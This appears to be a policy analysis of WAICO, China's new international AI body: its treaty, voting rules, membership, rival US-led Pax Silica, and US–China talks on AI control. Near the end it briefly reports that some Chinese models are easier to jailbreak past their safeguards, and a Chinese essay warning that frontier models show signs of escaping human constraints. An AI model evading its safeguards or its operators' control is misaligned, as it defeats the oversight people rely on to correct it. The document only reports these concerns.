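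WAICO's work on standards could have the longest effects. Once a country's hospitals or ministries have bought systems that follow one technical standard, switching to another is expensive, so a standard that members adopt through WAICO could outlast any training programme. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body that coordinates communications policy among post-Soviet states, summarises this function as "harmonizing technical standards". Magliveras reports looser wording, "align and coordinate", which would allow national differences.

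China may also have changed its first priority. Ma had said in 2025 that guidelines would come first, but SESEC's summary of WAICO's three work priorities lists capacity-building first, followed by the matching platform and support for the UN. In November, Guo likewise stressed practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. Training is easier to agree on than common rules, especially among governments as different as Brazil's and Myanmar's.

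#### Safety and the duties of members

Safety is one of the four purposes in Article 2, but none of the six functions deals with it specifically. WAICO could take up testing or incident reporting under "governance rules and technical standards" if the Council chose to. The earlier Action Plan was more specific, proposing emergency response and mutual recognition of safety assessments between countries. Vladimir Norov, a former secretary-general of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, told Xinhua he expected WAICO to work through compatible standards and mutual recognition of risk assessments. Mutual recognition is not among the six functions, so he is expressing a hope about how members will use WAICO.

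A member's clearest duty is to pay its annual contribution. WAICO's functions amount to aligning, sharing, encouraging and promoting, and none of them requires a government to test a model, restrict a developer or change a law. Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO will one day produce binding principles or guidelines, which it could then bring to the Global Dialogue as an organisation. The functions he lists do not rule this out. But a government would hardly expect a mandate to "align and coordinate" to let a two-thirds vote bind it against its will, and the first attempt to use the mandate that way would probably meet resistance.

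#### Organs, money and membership

Under Article 5, WAICO has two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council makes decisions and may create subsidiary bodies, and the Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. The Council elects its chairperson at an annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution" (Article 6). Magliveras notes that the Agreement gives no further details of the chairperson's powers, and he expects the Council to define them in its rules of procedure.

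Article 9 allows several sources of income. Members pay on a scale based on their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency for international mail. The UPU has ten classes plus one for the least developed countries, and members in the high classes pay many times as much as those in the low ones. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose the postal model, though using it avoids a long negotiation over a new scale.

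WAICO may also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and may earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve each outside contribution, which must not distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore pay for a WAICO programme that trains officials to use the company's models, if the Council agreed.

Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, but the Council approves applications, so a country could be refused if enough members objected. According to SESEC, the Council may also grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation, which would let a cautious government follow WAICO's work without joining.

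A member that wants to leave must give written notice at least a year ahead (Article 17), and it still owes any contributions from its time as a member. Neither Magliveras nor SESEC describes a procedure for settling disputes between members over what the Agreement means.

### How the Council would vote

Article 7 sets the quorum at two thirds of all members. The Council first tries to reach consensus. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", the Council can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. Votes are not weighted by financial contribution, so China's vote counts the same as Dominica's.

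If all 38 states that China counts were members, 26 of them (two thirds, rounded up) would have to attend. If exactly 26 attended and voted, a decision would need 18 votes, and 9 votes against would block it. The next table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Members | Present and voting | Votes to carry | Votes to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (quorum) | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 (quorum) | 14 | 7 |
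| 38 | 26 (quorum) | 18 | 9 |
| 38 | 38 | 26 | 13 |

At the minimum quorum, 18 of the 38 states could decide for all of them. With everyone present, the 13 African signatories could block any decision if they voted together. The Asian and African signatories together have 29 votes, three more than they would need to pass a decision. China has no formal veto under this rule, so it would have to rely on persuasion, its position as host and whatever money it offers.

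Magliveras gives slightly lower figures. He calculates that 13 votes would be enough with 29 members, but 13 out of 20 is 65 percent, just short of two thirds. He also warns that if WAICO started with three members, one state could carry a decision at a meeting of two. This could happen only if the other state abstained and abstentions did not count as votes, as is usual in international organisations. His broader worry holds, because any two of the three members could outvote the third.

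### Ratification and entry into force

The Agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it (Article 15). Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that the Standing Committee of China's legislature voted on 6 November 2026 to ratify it. On 18 November, Russia published a government decision to accept the Agreement, which normally has the same legal effect as ratifying it. Russian state news agency Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) adds that the Russian foreign ministry is to notify the Chinese government, so China apparently keeps the official record of who has joined.

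That makes two, and no third had become public by early December 2026. On the public record, the WAICO Agreement is therefore not yet in force. Guo's statement of 9 November is consistent with this, as he spoke of moving the preparations forward and making WAICO operational. China has not announced a head either. SESEC described the leadership as unsettled after the July signatures, and the Council cannot elect a chairperson until the Agreement is in force.

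Three ratifications is a very low threshold for a global organization. Magliveras sees the advantage of an early start, but thinks WAICO's future would be in doubt if few other signatories followed. In that case, some members might consider leaving. The number of ratifications in 2027 will be a better measure of support than the number of signatures, because ratifying commits a government to paying.

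### Where WAICO fits among other AI bodies

A month before the signing, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared the proposed organisation with 14 other international AI instruments and institutions. It used public documents to compare who could join each one and what it was for. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

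For the second question they scored how strongly each text emphasised certain principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1. They then combined five of the scores into one index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative result means that a text leans toward rights and safety, and a positive one that it leans toward sovereignty and development. Breadth of membership runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body. The emphasis on closing the AI divide runs from 0 to 2. The formalisation score, from 0 to 5, counts how many of five features a body has: a defined membership, voting rules, a public charter, a budget and a secretariat. Seven of the 15 cases show the range:

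| Instrument or body | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| The Initiative (2023) | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI (2025) | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| GPAI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
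| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues concluded that only WAICO and the Initiative combined universal membership with a clear leaning toward sovereignty and development. The statement by BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, has the same orientation as WAICO, but BRICS has selective membership. None of the eight Western and like-minded cases put development at the centre of its agenda, while six of the other seven did. Guey and colleagues considered three roles that WAICO might play: a competitor to the Western bodies, a complement to the UN, or a place where developing countries agree on a position to take to larger forums. They found that the third best fitted the evidence.

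However, the index is tilted toward sovereignty and development, which have three terms, while rights and safety have only two. The scale therefore runs from −2 to +3, and a text that fully emphasised all five principles would score +1, the same as UNESCO's recommendation. Whether the space WAICO fills was really empty depends partly on where one draws the line between +1.0 and +1.5. The formula also treats safety and development as opposites, although a government can want both and the Agreement names both among its purposes.

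The researchers acknowledge other limits. They had not formally checked whether different coders would reach the same scores, they chose the two axes on theoretical grounds, and they covered only 15 of more than a hundred bodies. They also had to score WAICO on China's stated plans. The Agreement has since made the formalisation score of 1 out of date, because WAICO now has a charter, voting rules and a defined list of signatories. It still lacks a working secretariat and a published budget.

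#### Testing the three predictions

Guey and colleagues made three predictions that readers could check once WAICO had members. They expected most members to be developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies, and this has happened. Russia, Belarus and Serbia are not usually considered developing countries, and Brunei and Oman are fairly rich, but most of the 37 members clearly belong to the Global South. This was easy to predict because most of the world's states are developing countries and the rich democracies had shown little interest in joining.

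They also expected no political or values-based condition for membership, and the text of Article 10 contains none. But the Council has the power to approve applications, so it could turn away a state without giving a political reason.

As predicted, WAICO's membership overlaps little with GPAI's. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. Kazakhstan may as well, since Raimbekova (2026), in *Kazakhstan Joins Global AI Partnership to Advance Trusted International Cooperation*, reported in June that it had joined a "Global AI Partnership", though that name could refer to another grouping. GPAI had 44 member countries after it merged with the OECD's work on AI in 2024. If those countries had signed the Agreement at the same rate as UN members in general, about eight of them would be in WAICO, rather than three or four.

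Guey and colleagues' explanation, that a small overlap reflects states choosing opposite sides, holds less well. Of GPAI's 44 countries, 38 were OECD members, and none of those has signed. But three of the other six (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore) did sign, so GPAI membership did not keep governments outside the OECD from joining WAICO. Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, a technology partnership led by the United States, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. These governments appear to be joining organizations on both sides and putting off a choice between them.

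### What China has pledged

China launched WAICO alongside some offers of practical help, the largest of which is 5,000 places in specialised AI training for developing countries. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, lists the places among the main results of WAIC 2026. They are for developing countries in general, so a government does not need to join WAICO to benefit. Spread evenly over the more than 130 members of the Group of 77, they would come to fewer than 40 per country. That could help a small ministry with no AI staff a great deal, but it would do little for a country the size of Indonesia.

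China also plans to introduce Mazu, an AI system for early warning of dangerous weather, in 30 countries. Two weeks after the signing, Norov told Xinhua that it could become a pilot project for Central Asia, where countries depend heavily on monitoring water and climate risks.

There is little evidence that China has kept either promise. In November, Guo gave no figures for training places filled or weather-warning systems installed, and described the practical cooperation as still to come. The lack of results is not yet a sign of failure, because a few months is a short time to train thousands of people. China can keep both promises before WAICO is in force, by running courses and installing the systems through agreements with individual governments.

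## How Western and other governments and analysts have responded

Western governments said little in public about the Initiative when Xi announced it in October 2023. The United States, the EU and Britain do not appear to have published formal replies, but they dealt with China on AI in other settings. All three signed the Bletchley declaration with China two weeks later. In November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, and officials held one round in Geneva in May 2024. Many developing countries responded indirectly that summer by sponsoring China's UN resolution, although Western governments sponsored it too.

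The United States became more openly competitive in 2025. One aim of its AI Action Plan, released that July, was to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Basu points out that the plan had no diplomatic agenda beyond that. At the start of 2026, the Trump administration left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes digital human rights, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build their cyber capacity. At the New Delhi AI summit, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said the United States wanted the world to use "the American AI stack", from chips upward.

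### Pax Silica and the draft letter

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded it with the United States, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ten more partners, including the EU, Germany and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in June 2026, and 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding. At a Brookings meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues, several participants asked what the initiative had to offer without a public roadmap.

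In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to those 35 governments, and The Jerusalem Post carried the story. The draft describes Pax Silica as a commitment that no country can hold "alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", and adds that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It is undated and names neither China nor WAICO. An anonymous American official told Reuters that the point was "you can't have it both ways". The State Department declined to comment on leaked documents, and Stanciuc reported on 19 August that it had still not sent the letter. The evidence for the American view of WAICO is therefore a draft and an anonymous comment, not a published policy.

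Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both WAICO and Pax Silica. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) attributes the choice to the country's "multi-vector" foreign policy of maintaining practical relations with competing powers. Kazakhstan also has bargaining power because it mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of what American civilian reactor operators received. Expelling it from Pax Silica would deprive Washington of a partner the group needs.

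The EU has not publicly taken a position on joining WAICO. China invited the European Commission to join in October 2026, and the Commission briefed national experts on the offer, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az, which cited unnamed sources of the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. The Agreement opens membership to states, so it is unclear how the Commission could become a full member. Observer status, which WAICO's Council may grant to intergovernmental organisations, would fit better. Britain does not appear to have taken a public position on WAICO either.

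European and American officials have been more direct about Serbia, an EU candidate since 2012. A European Commission spokesperson noted that Serbia had committed to align its laws with EU rules on AI, and the State Department warned that Serbia's economic prospects would depend on the partners it chooses now. Katiq reported both comments for Radio Free Europe in *SHBA-ja paralajmëron Serbinë për afrimin me Kinën në fushën e IA-së*. The officials were discussing Serbia's AI ties with China in general.

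### Who joined and who stayed out

India is not among the 37 known signatories, and its government does not appear to have given a reason. India belongs to the US-led Pax Silica, whose declaration it signed on 20 February 2026 at the AI summit in New Delhi. The American ambassador, Sergio Gor, had announced in January that Washington would invite India as a full member, according to IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China*.

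Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, is considering an invitation to WAICO. Its digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had no common position on either group. At least seven of ASEAN's 11 members have signed the Agreement. Dylan Loh, a foreign policy scholar in Singapore, thinks China and the US have put pressure on the region before but are now "much more prepared to do so publicly", according to NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026). Some people in the region also oppose the American offer. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) includes a photograph of a march against Pax Silica in Manila on 13 August.

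Few signatories have explained themselves at length. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, is a partial exception. He told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI, as Xinhua reported. For other countries the reasons are mostly inference:

- Serbia signed a memorandum on AI with China in Beijing on 25 May 2026, seven weeks before the Agreement, so WAICO extended a partnership it already had.
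- Indonesia has large Chinese investments in its e-commerce platforms and relies heavily on Huawei for its 5G networks. Cronin and Lai, in *How the US Can Counter China’s Emerging Tech Trap*, a commentary from the Hudson Institute in Washington, present these ties as the background to its quick endorsement.
- Brazil held the chair of BRICS in 2025, when the group issued a statement on AI with much the same emphasis on sovereignty and development.

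These ties make joining easier to understand, but they do not prove that any of the three governments accepts China's wider views on AI.

### State control of information

Basu argues that China governs AI mainly to entrench state control and wants international rules to reflect that. He expects China to use WAICO to form a preliminary consensus among members that it can then take to the UN. Training and exports would support the same effort, since a Chinese language model might censor material on topics such as the right to protest, wherever the model is run.

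Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, argues that WAICO could spread China's approach to AI governance without any binding rule. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, he says that institutions gradually change what people regard as best practice by convening governments, training officials, setting standards and building networks. WAICO would not have to replace any existing body, because its members could carry China's approach into more influential ones. Caster also cites the position paper on cyber governance that China presented at the UN in July 2026, which calls on countries to respect one another's "digital sovereignty". He interprets this as deference to state control of information.

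China's past conduct supports part of this argument. China proposed amendments on online content to the Global Digital Compact, but the need for consensus worked against them. A similar proposal would face fewer opponents in WAICO, which has no Western members and can decide by a two-thirds vote. However, the Agreement's known functions do not include regulating online content. Its signatories also include Brazil, Kenya and South Africa as well as Belarus, Iran and Russia.

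China already influences standards without WAICO. Semafor reports that Chinese companies helped shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance, which many developing countries adopted. China also led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving, which all the major car-making powers backed. The contrast suggests that support for a standard depends more on its subject than on who drafted it.

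Basu himself makes much of the counterargument. He notes that internet shutdowns and content blocking have spread to democracies such as India and Indonesia, mainly for domestic reasons, and that a decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy did not fully align developing countries with the two governments' positions. In May 2026 he added that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions. The signings in July made that last point out of date, but the others still hold, because a government can join for the training and ignore the doctrine.

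The evidence on censorship by the models is mixed. One group of testers found that an assistant built on DeepSeek reflected China's views on Taiwan in its answers. Samm Sacks, a China analyst cited by Semafor, says that Chinese open models do not censor uniformly, that some will answer questions abroad that they might refuse in China, and that users can change the restrictions. Being able to change them helps a government with skilled engineers more than one that installs a finished product.

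### Dependence on Chinese technology

Cronin and Lai compare China's AI diplomacy to the debt trap that critics saw in its infrastructure lending. A country that takes Chinese cloud services, models, identity systems, standards and training together would find each harder to replace because of the others. They argue that this would give China lasting political leverage as well as making the country commercially dependent. A State Department spokesperson made a similar criticism of China's supply of cheap AI in general, describing to Semafor "initial promises of partnership that give way to dependency on Chinese infrastructure".

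The opposing case starts from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Wang Jian, the architect of Alibaba's cloud business, told Semafor that "having a choice for the rest of the world is very important". Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, writes in CEIAS that nobody can charge a lasting premium for a model others can run themselves. She means this as a warning about Chinese companies' profits, but it is good news for buyers, at least as far as models are concerned.

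Two of WAICO's African signatories, Tanzania and Cameroon, are keeping several suppliers. Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads Tanzania's ICT Commission, is developing a national model on which local startups can build with either Chinese or American AI. Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, yet Mwasaga told Semafor that "America leads the pack". Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Neither country appears locked into a Chinese system, though both projects are at an early stage.

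Download figures do not settle the question, because they include tests and repeat copies and so do not measure how many ministries or companies depend on the models. Stanciuc gives three billion downloads in six months for Alibaba's Qwen models, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama across 2026. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, gives nearly one billion cumulative downloads for Qwen, so the two sources evidently count different things.

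Countries can keep using the Chinese models they have already downloaded, but their access to future ones is less secure. Chatham House cites reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models. Access to American models has also proved unreliable. In June 2026, US export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models disrupted foreign companies and governments that used them, and many Pax Silica signatories then asked for reassurance about access.

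The danger of dependence is therefore real for data centres, networks and the standards that connect them, but weaker for the models. Cronin and Lai propose that the United States offer a better package, including finance and training, through an emerging programme called AI Spark. They write that the aim is not to make countries choose Washington over Beijing, but the State Department's draft letter would make them do so.

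### WAICO and the UN

Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as operating outside the UN system. Caster goes further and calls it part of a strategy to build parallel institutions under Chinese leadership. This criticism has some merit because China has insisted since 2023 that AI governance belongs at the UN.

António Guterres gave WAICO a warmer reception. He attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day, where he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency. He was linking WAICO to an earlier Chinese proposal, not giving it a role in the UN's own work. He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed "a seat at the table".

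Basu expects WAICO to complement China's efforts at the UN, which is compatible with Caster's worry. If WAICO's members agreed on a position in Shanghai and then voted together in New York, they would strengthen the UN as a forum but leave less room for compromise within it. This kind of coordination is ordinary, and the Group of 77 and the EU already do it. The next Global Dialogue, in May 2027, will be the first good opportunity for WAICO's members to try it.

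The United States is badly placed to defend the UN against a competitor because it voted against the Scientific Panel, calling it an overreach of the UN's mandate. Some participants at the Brookings meeting feared that WAICO and Pax Silica together would turn AI governance into a contest between two camps. One thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate many existing institutions, an arrangement that could include WAICO.

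### A container for existing projects

Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, doubts that WAICO is mainly a rule-making body. On present evidence, she sees it as "an institutionalized container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. WAICO could still help Beijing gain new partners, build a steady group of supporters at the UN and open markets for Chinese AI. Norms would then spread more through the systems that countries install than through official documents.

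The training pledge fits her description, as Chatham House reports that China plans to provide the 5,000 places through cooperation centres in ASEAN, the African Union, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, all of which are older than WAICO. In *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, an article for the Washington-based Jamestown Foundation, Thome (2026) likewise finds that little is known about how WAICO will work. She sees its membership growth as a useful indicator of China's influence.

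Participants at the Brookings meeting were harsher, saying WAICO was more for show than a source of clear commitments. They also said, wrongly, that it had few African participants; ten of the 29 original signatories were African. Their criticism of its commitments is better supported, since members' only clear duty is to pay their contributions.

The treaty is more than a new label, however, because it provides for a budget and voting rules. If many members ratify it, they will have a say over projects that China used to arrange with each of them separately. Blablová's description is accurate for 2026 but could become outdated if the Council is active.

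### Whether outsiders should engage

The journal Nature argued in a 2025 editorial that other countries should engage with China's proposal. Chatham House's analysis suggests that ignoring WAICO may not work, though it does not call for engagement. China's capable, cheap models give it an audience for its rules, and a Chinese official told the think tank privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly. If other countries wait, members could settle on technical standards without them.

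Caster objects that participation lends legitimacy. He calls Serbia's signature "a wake-up call" for Europe and wants it to watch which countries follow. Georgia, another EU candidate, signed two weeks after Serbia. Blablová sees a possible benefit in involvement, because WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged stricter testing. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones.

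Observer status would address much of Caster's concern, because a European government could follow the standards work and press for testing without paying dues or endorsing decisions. But the government would have to wait until the Agreement is in force and a Council exists to grant it that status. It is unknown whether Washington would treat an observer as a member of a "duplicative initiative".

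### Frontier safety and the US–China talks

WAICO is an unlikely place to negotiate limits on the most capable models. China is the only signatory whose companies build models near the frontier, and the diplomatic texts behind WAICO do not mention loss of control. Pax Silica deals mainly with supply chains, so it is no substitute. Cronin and Lai cite an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that China's lag behind the United States has narrowed from about nine months to four or five. Any effective agreement on frontier systems would therefore need to include both countries.

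The United States and China have started to discuss AI directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) gives both sides' versions of those talks, and *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reports a claim by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about military decisions.

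| Subject | What is public | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September | Announcement after the summit | United States |
| "Joint guardrails", November | Trump's remark that the leaders agreed some were needed, without details | United States |
| AI "always under human control", November | China's account of the talks | China |
| Humans always involved in military decisions made with AI, November | Bessent's remark; absent from the written statements after the talks | United States |

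The Chinese phrase on human control repeats the 2023 Initiative almost word for word, so it is not a new concession. Chatham House adds that in China "human control" effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the internet regulator. That fairly describes who would exercise control, but Chinese technical guidance also uses the idea literally, to mean keeping a system from escaping its operators.

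Bessent's claim would be the most important of the four if China confirmed it. As a narrower precedent, both governments recorded in writing in November 2024 that Biden and Xi had agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An incident channel could be useful sooner if the two sides agree on what counts as an incident and who must answer a call. Neither government has published such details.

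Beijing's public language on extreme risk also changed that month. Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay does not bind Chinese developers, but it makes it easier for Chinese officials to raise the subject abroad.

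WAICO could still help after a model is released. Many of its members will run open-weight systems that developers cannot recall, and they will need to test these systems, fix flaws and tell one another about accidents. Participants at the Brookings meeting said the United States and China could cooperate on responding to incidents with open-weight models. If the two countries agreed on a procedure, WAICO could train its members to use it.
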